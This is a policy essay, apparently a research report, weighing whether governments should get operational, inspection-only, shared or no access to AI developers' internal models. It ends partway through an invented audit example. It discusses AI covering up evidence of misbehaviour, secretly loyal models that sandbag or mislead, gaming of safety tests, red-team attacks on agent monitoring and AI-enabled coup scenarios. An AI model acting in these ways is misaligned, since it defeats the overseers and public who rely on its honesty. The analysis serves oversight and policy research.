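Glasswing is a poor example of the route to a coup. It made access less exclusive by letting people at many outside organisations see what Mythos could do. It also matched Forethought's advice to give powerful cyber tools first to those who secure critical systems. The stronger complaint is that the developer decided who got access. CISA and the NSA have since obtained versions of Mythos, which shows that the government could catch up by negotiating. Supporters of a guarantee would reply that a state's ability to defend its networks shouldn't depend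 on how a negotiation goes.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticized the government's response and warned that officials could use restrictions on access as political leverage over the industry. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observed that Executive Order 14409 strengthens the state's claim to "see" and assess a model before anyone else. That claim is much narrower than a right to use internal models alongside the developer's staff.

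### What a state with weaker models could not do

The most persuasive argument about defence is that foreign spies could steal an internal model that the US government has never used. They would then have better cyber tools than the people protecting American infrastructure, as the America First Policy Institute points out. With equal access, agencies could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before an enemy had anything comparable. The argument applies to any developer that spies might target, even one that is neither hostile nor careless. It supports operational access in particular, because agencies would have to run the model across a great many systems, and a few weeks of testing would not be enough.

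In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond imagines what weak law enforcement might look like in the 2030s under an American government that has barely changed. AI tax advisers make everyone's affairs so convoluted that the tax authority can audit far fewer people. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and regulators enforce only a small fraction of their rules. People turn to private arbitration, security and inspection, and the state depends on contractors for its remaining capacity. As a small-scale precedent, Hammond cites New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and ride-sharing companies' ratings and monitoring replaced much of the work of the city's taxi commission.

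Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, call the extreme form of this an "absent Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It could happen if private groups adopted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as skilled people at most mental work, faster than government did. They also warn of a "despotic Leviathan", a state that AI has made too strong. They want more capable public institutions with technical and legal safeguards, but do not call for a right of access to private models.

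The trouble in Hammond's scenario comes mostly from tools that anyone can buy. If taxpayers are using commercial AI, a tax office that can buy the same products already has access parity with them, and its problem is slow adoption. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) found signs of this in the US government. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and the defence department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. A right to internal models might therefore strengthen the military and the intelligence agencies while doing little for the officials who collect taxes or inspect workplaces. Worries about ordinary law enforcement are a better argument for helping agencies keep up with the public than for giving them the same access as a developer's staff.

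Checking a developer's claims differs from the other tasks because the state's opponent may have the better model. Suppose a company's leaders have used their best AI to give a new model a hidden loyalty to them. Auditors with weaker AI might never find it, but they would have a better chance of spotting something odd in the code or training data if they had the same AI as the company. Of the three tasks in the third premise, this one gives the clearest reason for the state to have the same access as the developer's own staff.

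A state also has powers that don't depend on AI. In June, a letter from the US commerce secretary was enough to ban foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. The government could presumably compel a company again with a court order or the police. But officials can only restrict what they know about. According to the America First Policy Institute, the leaked text of the letter named just those two models, and some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month without any controls. If so, foreign employees may have been free to use a stronger model than the two they were banned from using.

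### Losing access at the wrong moment

The state can also lose access when no company wants to cut it off, as happened after the June order. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic pulled the models entirely because complying was so complicated. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply selected partners again.

A promise by Anthropic not to withdraw the model at will could have limited the damage, even though the cause was the government's own decision. A contract might have required Anthropic to maintain a separate service for American officials, which it could have kept running while it worked out how to screen everyone else.

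Companies have also refused access for their own reasons. Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms on lawful use, and it declined to submit some models to UK AISI. These were disputes over conditions and testing. The fourth premise concerns a developer switching off a government's system in an emergency, and there is no known case of that. The premise matters most if the developer itself is the threat, since a company whose leaders were trying to seize power would be very unlikely to keep serving the agencies trying to stop them.

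Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, raises a similar concern without supposing any plot. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays he and Michael Horowitz wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, Nguyen argues from the government's dependence on private companies. Cloud companies own the computing infrastructure that national security agencies rely on, and frontier developers own the models. The government is a large customer for a technology it did not design, cannot replicate and "cannot easily walk away from", so it has to use contracts to gain the control it lacks as a customer.

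Nguyen supports NSPM-11's protection against vendors disabling, degrading or substantially changing systems without the government's approval. He also wants several competing suppliers, government capacity to test models, and legislation from Congress to make the main elements last. Ending the contract, the final sanction, hurts the supplier but also leaves the agency without the model. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of a leading developer's talent and technology.

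None of Nguyen's remedies requires parity. An agency can depend completely on a year-old model, and a firm contract for that model would protect the agency better than a loose promise of the newest one. Parity could even deepen the dependence if officials moved more of their work onto machines the developer controls. His argument therefore supports guaranteed access much more than it supports parity.

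### What equal access would leave undone

The fifth premise is the weakest because equal access gives the state the same tool as the developer but doesn't stop the developer from using it. If a developer's leaders launched a cyberattack, agencies with the same model could find and repair vulnerabilities faster than without it. But the attackers would need only one vulnerability that the agencies had missed, and they could choose when to strike.

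Officials who use a model would also learn what it can do, and so what to prepare for, but little about what the developer is doing with it. They would not discover a secret project inside the company. The company could also run the model on a far larger scale. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a developer could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain. A ministry with a few thousand copies would have formal parity but far less capacity.

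The model might not work equally well for the government and the developer. An AI that is secretly loyal to someone could help that person fully while deliberately doing poor work for everyone else, or giving opponents misleading advice. A government that trusted such a model could end up worse off than if it had never used it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar deal with these problems by making access one measure among many. They want developers to disclose who is using their AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Independent auditors would examine the models' internal workings and training data for hidden loyalties, and security controls would apply even to the most senior executives. The armed forces would buy AI from several developers, so that one compromised model could not control everything. They also suggest contracts that let both the government and the company veto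 especially dangerous projects. The veto would let officials stop a company, which access alone does not.

The America First Policy Institute comes closest to asking for parity outright. It proposes that the president require leading companies to submit a covered model to agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury as soon as the model equals or beats the company's best. As an alternative, it proposes monthly reports on what internal models can do, how much computing power they use and where they are vulnerable. The two measures would work better together, because officials could learn from the reports which models to ask for and use their access to check whether the reports were true. Agencies could also use a strong model to search millions of records of a developer's internal AI use for signs of misconduct, provided the law required the company to keep those records and hand them over.

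## The case for access to inspect but not to use

To check whether a developer's reports are true, a government needs people who can examine the models, but it doesn't need to use them in its ministries. Under inspection-only access, the state would have a legal right to examine every frontier model, including internal ones, without operational access.

The main argument for limiting governments to inspection is that knowledge about a model is easier and safer to share than access to it. If a few inspectors find that an internal model can break into well-defended networks, they can warn CISA, which can warn hospitals and banks. None of these organisations needs access to the model to act on the warning. Operational access would also give officials a powerful tool, and Forethought's warnings about coups apply to heads of state as well as to company leaders. Inspectors pose a smaller risk because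 there are few of them and the developer can log what they ask a model to do.

The argument is weakest for cyber defence, because running a model across a country's networks to find and fix flaws goes well beyond inspecting it. With only a right to inspect, the state would have to negotiate for that use, as CISA did for Mythos Preview, or ask the developer to do the scanning.

Auditors might need AI as good as the developer's to find hidden loyalties in a model, but a right to inspect can let them use the developer's models during the inspection. When METR examined Anthropic's research in 2026, the company gave it free use of its AI, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Government inspectors could get similar access that ended with the inspection. They would also want models from other developers, since a disloyal model may be of little help in finding its own disloyalty.

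### What inspectors would need

METR's work inside the companies gives a fair idea of what an inspection involves. Inspectors need model versions without safeguards, which UK AISI and CAISI often get. They also need to test the protections the developer relies on, which for internal models include systems that monitor what AI agents do inside the company. METR's *Updates* describe two such tests in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, employees of METR and the safety group Redwood Research, one from each, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A right to inspect would therefore need to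 include return visits to check such fixes.

Logs of internal use can show which tasks staff gave a model, how long it worked alone and whether anyone checked the results. They are useful only if they are complete. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their recording tools as security-critical infrastructure.

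Developers publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. Inspectors who know what a developer trained its models on have a better chance of telling.

Interviews with staff are needed because much of the evidence is ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about fifteen interviews. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Interviews can also uncover early signs of change that are not yet in the data. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described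 "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

A thorough assessment can take longer than the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. Each three-week attack on a monitoring system would fit into the window, but the whole assessment would not. A window before release is also poorly suited to models that the developer's staff are already using. METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing at deployment is not enough.

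A continuing presence inside the company would suit internal models better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does, which amounts to parity of knowledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. This also limits the security risk, because the evaluators don't need their own copy of a model. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

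### What developers could report themselves

Inspections are slow and need scarce experts, so it makes sense for developers to report routine facts and for inspectors to check them. In October 2026 the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal would give Washington a closer look at this work while the Super Intelligence Force is still deciding how the government should deal with developers.

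Charnock and colleagues describe in more detail what a developer should report. The table pairs some questions from their four categories with checks an inspector could make.

| Category | Questions for the developer | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models score on tests of AI research? How far do they diverge from public models? | Run the same tests on the internal models |
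| Usage | How long do models work without human steering? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Search the logs and examine a sample of changes |
| Safety measures | What monitoring is in place? Has the developer tested whether a model can fool it? | Attack the monitoring |
| Governance | Who can use internal models, and for what? Which uses are forbidden? | Compare access records with the rules and interview staff |

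If companies find the full list too burdensome, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the bad behaviour a developer watches for and its planned response, the difference in capabilities between internal and public models, safety measures, and human review of changes to training. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. That is less often than the monthly reports the America First Policy Institute wants, but matches the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require.

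A developer could understate a risk in its reports without anyone noticing, as with SB 53's summaries. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. They add that a company under pressure to publish may avoid looking too closely at its own practices. Inspectors help with both problems because they can look for things the company has not written down.

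### What METR learned inside Anthropic

A developer can also write a report that is accurate but not very informative. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report and gave METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the two versions say about AI's effect on the company's research. Anthropic told the public that AI had made the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97.

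The public wording was therefore defensible, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.3 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

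A lighter review in October also showed the value of seeing unpublished material. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

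The eleven-week assessment went much deeper. METR saw data on training, computing power and headcount, as well as scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. It used this information to estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, a conclusion that would be hard to establish from outside the company.

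Scores for unreleased models also made the acceleration easier to see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a small change given that METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since people at the companies had been saying much the same for some time, but inspection is worth more to a government that doesn't want to rely on what they say.

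Inspecting only one company leaves some questions open. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors'. Inspectors with equal access to every developer could investigate both explanations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have voluntarily accepted something like this once, when they let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

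### What Anthropic withheld

Readers of the November assessment cannot check its central conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

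Government inspectors could show such evidence to officials without giving it to competitors. But the public would be no better informed, and might learn less than it does from METR if the state classified the results. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She also thinks companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. By her standard, a secret government verdict that a model is safe would be worth little. A law could at least copy one of METR's terms by giving inspectors the right to disclose when their findings depend significantly on redacted information.

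The assessment also shows why inspectors need a guarantee. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the October review, although it allowed the review to appear without redactions. A statutory right of access would stop a developer from ending a line of inquiry and let inspectors criticise a company without fear of losing access.

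Guaranteed access to inspect would not make inspectors fully independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but one member of its team discussed a role with the company and received an offer. The employee declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. Government inspectors would be at least as attractive to the companies they inspect as METR's staff are, and would probably be paid less.

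### Keeping up without daily use

People who see a model only during inspections may not learn how to get the best results from it, so they may underestimate what it can do. Developers' staff use these models every day, with far more computing power. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, puts the difference at roughly 10,000 times, though this is a loose figure. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

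Experienced evaluators can misjudge the pace of progress too. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Access corrected their mistake, which suggests that the objection applies more to brief inspections than to long ones. Inspectors who spend months inside a company, use its models for their own analysis and talk to the staff who know those models best should not fall far behind.

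Inspectors who never analyse intelligence or draft a regulation may misjudge how well a model does such work, and developers' staff may not know either. An inspection body could borrow specialists from other agencies to set realistic tasks, as CAISI does for its testing. That would solve much of this problem without letting those agencies use the model for their own business. The state may also be unable to hire enough skilled people, but operational access would face the same difficulty.

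### Inspectors who cannot block a release

Like METR, a government body with only a right to inspect could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. Even a power to block release would achieve little for internal models, because staff are already using them.

Reviewers can still change what a willing company does. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, updated its review in May, and expected the company to revise its public report along the lines discussed there. The patches OpenAI reported are another example. But a company that disagreed with its inspectors, or was in a hurry, could ignore them.

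State inspectors would have more influence than METR because they could report to people with legal powers. The commerce secretary's letter in June showed how quickly the US government can restrict a model it knows about. Congress can also demand information. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that it subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. A subpoena could obtain existing documents, but it is a poor substitute for a standing right to run new tests.

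Keeping the power to block a project separate from inspection may also make the findings more reliable. Staff may speak more openly to inspectors who cannot halt their project on the spot, and a body that only reports facts has less reason to distort them to justify a decision it has already made. Another authority could then decide whether to act on the findings, if the law gave it that power.

Inspectors would be most effective if the law set clear duties for developers. In August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill in Congress, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. He was pushing for a committee to consider and amend the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). A legal duty to contain a model would give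 inspectors a definite requirement to check, and a regulator could have grounds to act on a breach. Without such a duty, inspectors could report that a company's containment looked weak, but the company might not have broken any law.

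## The case against any guarantee

Some people would give the state no special claim on private AI companies, not even a right to inspect. Agencies would buy AI on the same terms as other customers, and a developer could refuse to sell to them. Their main argument is that a state already has police, armies, courts and taxes, so giving it AI as capable as a frontier developer's would make it far stronger than any company.

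The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, comes closest to holding the whole position. He thinks AI gives everyone more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has 1,000 times a company's power to coerce people, and that AI multiplies the power each already has. With equal AI, the ratio stays at 1,000. The company would need AI 1,000 times as effective to match the government, so a government whose models were a few months behind would lose little of its advantage.

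### What a state can do with ordinary models

Patel estimates the cost of having AI watch all of America's roughly 100 million security cameras. If a model processes one frame every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (units of data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, each camera costs about $315 a year and the whole country about $30 billion. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold every year, which would lower the national cost to about $300 million after two years. A company could run the same model, but it could not demand the footage or arrest anyone.

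*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor, argues that AI enlarges powers American presidents already hold. In law enforcement, for example, Congress set harsh penalties expecting that prosecutors would have time only for serious cases. An AI system that found every visa overstay or tax error would remove that limit, and the president could say he was merely enforcing the law. Rozenshtein's other examples include emergency powers, government messaging and secrecy in national security. AI could also make millions of decisions across the executive branch follow the president's preferences, which no president has been able to do with human staff.

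Those staff have also been a safeguard against abuse of power. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, notes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that East Germany needed one percent of its population as informants, on top of its full-time secret police. He imagines an American tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Even a well-behaved AI agent might not detect that someone had picked its target for political reasons, whereas a human auditor who follows the news could.

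These examples support the claim about asymmetry, but they do not by themselves establish the case against a guarantee, because none of them needs an internal model. Barak thinks current models can already do, or nearly do, much of a tax agency's work, and Patel expects freely available models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028. A government that bought AI like any other customer could do all of this. The case against a guarantee therefore depends on what more a government could do with better models and a right of access that the developer cannot refuse.

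### Heads of state and generals

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, without ranking them, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In their Forethought report, they cite history as one reason to worry about the first two groups. Military or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Such coups are rare in mature democracies, but elected leaders can also dismantle the checks on their power step by step. Davidson's main example in his AXRP interview is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

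Officials also have authority that company leaders lack. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so can publicly justify wanting military AI to obey him. Davidson thinks current American law might allow robot soldiers that simply follow the commander-in-chief. Such robots would remove an obstacle to illegal orders, since human soldiers can refuse them and, in the United States, most would expect their colleagues to refuse too.

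A president can do much of this in plain sight, whereas a company has to hide its plans. If a developer gave a model a secret loyalty, someone might discover it years later with a better test. The company would also have to get that loyalty into hundreds of different military systems without being caught by contractors and security staff looking for sabotage. But a company has exclusive access to its best models by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". While explaining it, he wondered whether it should be higher, since either a company or the executive could stage one.

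Guaranteed operational access would reduce the head of state's disadvantage. His staff could ask an internal model how to get loyal AI into the armed forces, and whether the systems already there would support a coup. Forethought also describes a military version, in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser and the few with clearance for the most advanced cyber tools hack it. The adviser then tells everyone that a coup has broad support, and nobody resists. A secret programme for using internal models could create such a group of cleared officers.

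The guarantee would also weaken the developer's power to refuse. The report counts a supplier's terms of service among the few safeguards that a government cannot change on its own, and a law guaranteeing access regardless of those terms would override them. The report favors giving the best models to the legislature and outside auditors as well as the state, so that no one group has exclusive access.

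### Who decides whom to arm

In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) replies that a state is supposed to be stronger than any company, because without a monopoly on force it could not make laws or keep the public safe. Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. Smith expects frontier AI to become at least as dangerous as those weapons. A company with full control of it would then rival the government, and several such companies would be like warlords.

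Patel and Smith disagree mainly about whether AI multiplies the force someone already has or replaces it. If AI multiplies force, a state with slightly worse models remains far ahead. If a good enough model can design weapons, run factories and break into an army's systems, the state's existing forces may count for little. Smith's view is a forecast, and Ben Thompson, a technology analyst he quotes in support, concedes that current models do not rival the US military.

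Thompson's other objection already applies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected, yet he can restrict what the armed forces do with the company's models. Powerful AI remains political even if the state has no guarantee, because someone still has to choose which agencies, companies and foreign governments get the strongest models. Without a guarantee, that choice belongs largely to company executives, as when Anthropic picked the partners for Project Glasswing.

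Those executives could also supply the president whom opponents of a guarantee fear. Davidson told AXRP that no explicit checks would stop the US executive branch from demanding models without guardrails, and that a handful of companies might be in a weak position to resist. A president with bad intentions needs only one capable supplier to agree. Competition makes agreement more likely, because a company that refuses leaves the contract to its rivals. Patel accepts this point and expects that if the three leading developers all refused to help with mass surveillance, another vendor would be able and willing to help within a year.

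The best reply to the asymmetry argument is that, without a guarantee, governments and developers bargain privately under few rules. Opponents of a guarantee can answer that leaving several executives free to refuse is still better than passing a law that forbids refusal. That is a good reason to reject an unconditional right of access, but a weaker reason to reject a law that limits what officials may do with the models.

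### Precedent abroad

Patel argues that the United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI so that free societies can defend themselves. He asks what the point would be if Washington adopted the Chinese principle that no company may refuse the state. The argument extends to other countries, because if democracies claim a right to internal models, authoritarian governments will claim one too, and a developer with offices or data centres in their territory will find it harder to object on principle.

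However, Davidson's remarks to AXRP suggest that autocracies don't need an American precedent. Rulers in countries such as China and Russia have already done at least half the work of an executive coup, and he expects China to build its own powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies. The precedent would matter more in countries that depend on American models and still have courts or newspapers able to resist a demand for guaranteed access.

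Democracies may also react. Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, discussed this in March in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. Foreign governments already fear that an American president who is angry with a country, such as Brazil, will switch off public services there that run on American models. Ball compares AI developers with Apple, which customers trust partly because it refused to give the FBI data from a gunman's iPhone. He thinks pressure on AI companies will push customers towards open models, which they can run themselves.

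Ball's warning applies only in part, because a right for American agencies to use a model would not let them disable it for anyone else. The move away from American models would also be slow. Ball is fairly pessimistic about open models over the next five years, and he and the host, Nathan Lambert, think the leading American companies are pulling further ahead of these models.

### Investors and reluctant suppliers

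Ball also argues from incentives. Smith quotes an essay in which Ball says the government, by threatening Anthropic after their dispute over terms, told every investor and company to "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". Ball sees this as an attack on private property. By Gizmodo's account, he thinks the Pentagon was entitled to cancel its contracts but not to bar other companies from dealing with Anthropic. By the same reasoning, developers would have less reason to build their next model if they expected the state to compel access to it. Ball now has a stake in the matter, because in June he announced he was joining OpenAI to work on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

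The argument that a guarantee would discourage investment is strong against seizure or underpayment, but not against a paid service. If agencies paid the market price, the developer would lose little except the chance to use its chips for something else. OpenAI already offers American governments usage at half price, though no law requires it. A right to copy the weights of an unreleased model would be far more worrying, because one leak could destroy the developer's lead. A clear law might even reassure investors, who now have to guess what officials will demand next.

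The freedom to refuse a customer is a matter of principle more than money. Patel rejects the idea that citizens have a duty to help an elected leader spy on the public or punish opponents. He would also leave the government free to refuse a supplier. As defence secretary, he would probably have declined Anthropic's terms, because an army cannot let a private company hold a "kill switch" over technology it relies on.

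A government can walk away from a developer whose limits it rejects only while it has another suitable supplier. If every leading developer set similar limits, the armed forces would have to accept them or use worse models, and a few executives would in effect be making defence policy. But compelling a company to help with work it finds abhorrent is a serious step, even when the work is legal. Inspection intrudes much less on a company's freedom to refuse, because the company has to open its systems but does not have to take part in anything the government does with AI.

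### Competition and ordinary law

If the state has no special claim, something else has to restrain the companies. Patel relies on competition and on laws against particular harms. A government that can buy from half a dozen competitors has little reason to force one company to sell. On laws, he compares AI to the industrial revolution, which produced chemical weapons and aerial bombing. Free societies restricted dangerous uses without claiming control of every factory. He would outlaw destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and government abuses, such as AI-powered surveillance.

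Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, also trusts the market. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he says agencies should use AI but should not build it or own the companies that do. He expects that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished, and cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov. However, he is arguing against a public AI developer, and a right of access would leave development to private companies.

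AI developers compete with one another, but they rely largely on a few suppliers. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. And if all the leading developers keep their best models for internal use, the government can't get access to them by turning to a competitor.

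Bans have a similar limit, because officials cannot enforce a rule against misuse inside a company without knowing what happens there. This makes inspection the hardest kind of guarantee to argue against. Patel worries that even regulators could stretch terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish a company whose model produced criticism of the president's tariffs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball worries about intelligence agencies testing models the public has never heard of against secret standards. Both concerns are good reasons to limit inspectors' powers and secrecy, but not to keep inspectors out.

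### Evidence that would test the asymmetry argument

The events of 2026 mostly support the claim that the state is stronger. A single letter in June led Anthropic to withdraw two models for all users. Patel lists other ways to hurt a company that resists, including control over power plant permits, antitrust cases and pressure on its chip and cloud suppliers. The argument would be stronger still if agencies used AI to open many more investigations with fewer staff, especially against the government's opponents, or if armed forces deployed weapons controlled by one office.

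The argument would be much weaker if a developer defied a lawful order and got away with it, or if a private company built large numbers of robots that the state could not inspect or seize. Patel says he would no longer accept leaving the technology in private hands if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers and its lead looked insurmountable. It is therefore worth watching whether developers' leads, so far a matter of months, grow longer.

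The state could also lose power to people acting independently of AI companies. Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that widely available, capable AI is eroding states' monopoly on violence. A series of serious attacks by small groups using public models would support his argument. Such attacks would weaken the claim that the state's power is secure, but they would not show that the companies are the threat.

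Whether a guarantee would make the state more dangerous depends on how much better internal models are than public ones at the tasks an autocrat cares about. If last year's public model can already read camera footage and pick out tax returns, refusing a guarantee won't stop officials from abusing those abilities. But early access to the next generation could give officials hacking abilities that their opponents lack. On AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors succeeded every time. Similar tests of political strategy, or of getting around the safeguards in military AI, would show whether newer models have a comparable advantage in the skills most useful in a coup.

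## The case for sharing access beyond the executive

A guarantee of access for "the state" would in practice mostly serve the executive, because the agencies that most want frontier models, such as the NSA, answer to the president. Forethought's report on coups warns about presidents as well as company leaders, and treats exclusive access as dangerous whoever has it. If so, guaranteed access to the best models should extend to legislatures, courts, auditors, independent researchers and more than one agency.

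The case for sharing access more widely does not depend on whether companies or governments are the greater threat. Suppose a developer's leaders have a far better model than anyone else. If the president gets access too, the two might restrain each other, but they might also end that restraint with one private deal, trading contracts and lenient regulation for loyal AI. Such a deal would be much harder to arrange if they also had to win over a legislature that includes the opposition, an auditor they cannot dismiss and several research groups with their own funding, all of which had access.

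It also matters who decides who gets access. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* criticized Project Glasswing for leaving a few private actors to decide who could prepare for an attack. If only the executive had parity, that decision would rest with the company, the president or both.

### How the holders would check one another

Forethought advises developers to share capabilities with several independent stakeholders. It also advises governments to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. The table extends this advice to courts and separate agencies.

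| Holder | What it would use a model for | Whom it would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's audit office | Re-examining decisions a ministry made with AI | The executive | Needs the ministry's records |
| Courts, through appointed experts | Testing claims about a model in a case | The executive and companies | Act only when someone brings a case |
| Independent auditors | Looking for hidden loyalties | Developers | May depend on a developer's goodwill |
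| Outside researchers | Safety research and tests of official claims | Developers and, through publication, governments | No legal powers |
| Several agencies | Their own work, with models from different suppliers | One another | Answer to the same president |

Sharing access beyond the executive could remove a plotter's advantage in planning. Forethought expects AI could help a leader find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. If the legislature's lawyers had the same model, they could look for those weaknesses too and try to close them first. Shared access would also help auditors look for secret loyalties.

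Those given access would need, as well as the models, information such as the disclosures Forethought wants from developers. Otherwise a legislature might believe it had the best model when the company had a better one.

Governments can share access without handing out unrestricted copies. Forethought also wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and to prevent access to versions without guardrails. If the guardrails worked, an audit office could have a model as capable as the president's, and neither the office nor the president could use their model to plan a coup.

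Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It replies that one person cannot remove all of them, and that leaders may not consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. It adds that even the powerful have reason to support strong protections if they imagine not knowing who will end up in control. This argument should appeal to parties that expect to lose some elections, but a leader who is confident of staying in office has less reason to agree.

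### An audit office with the ministry's model

A made-up example shows what a legislature could gain. A tax ministry uses AI to choose which returns to investigate, and the legislature's audit office suspects it of singling out donors to the opposition. The ministry investigates 1% of all returns but has picked 400 of the 20,000 donors, or 2%. It says this is because donors tend to have complicated finances.

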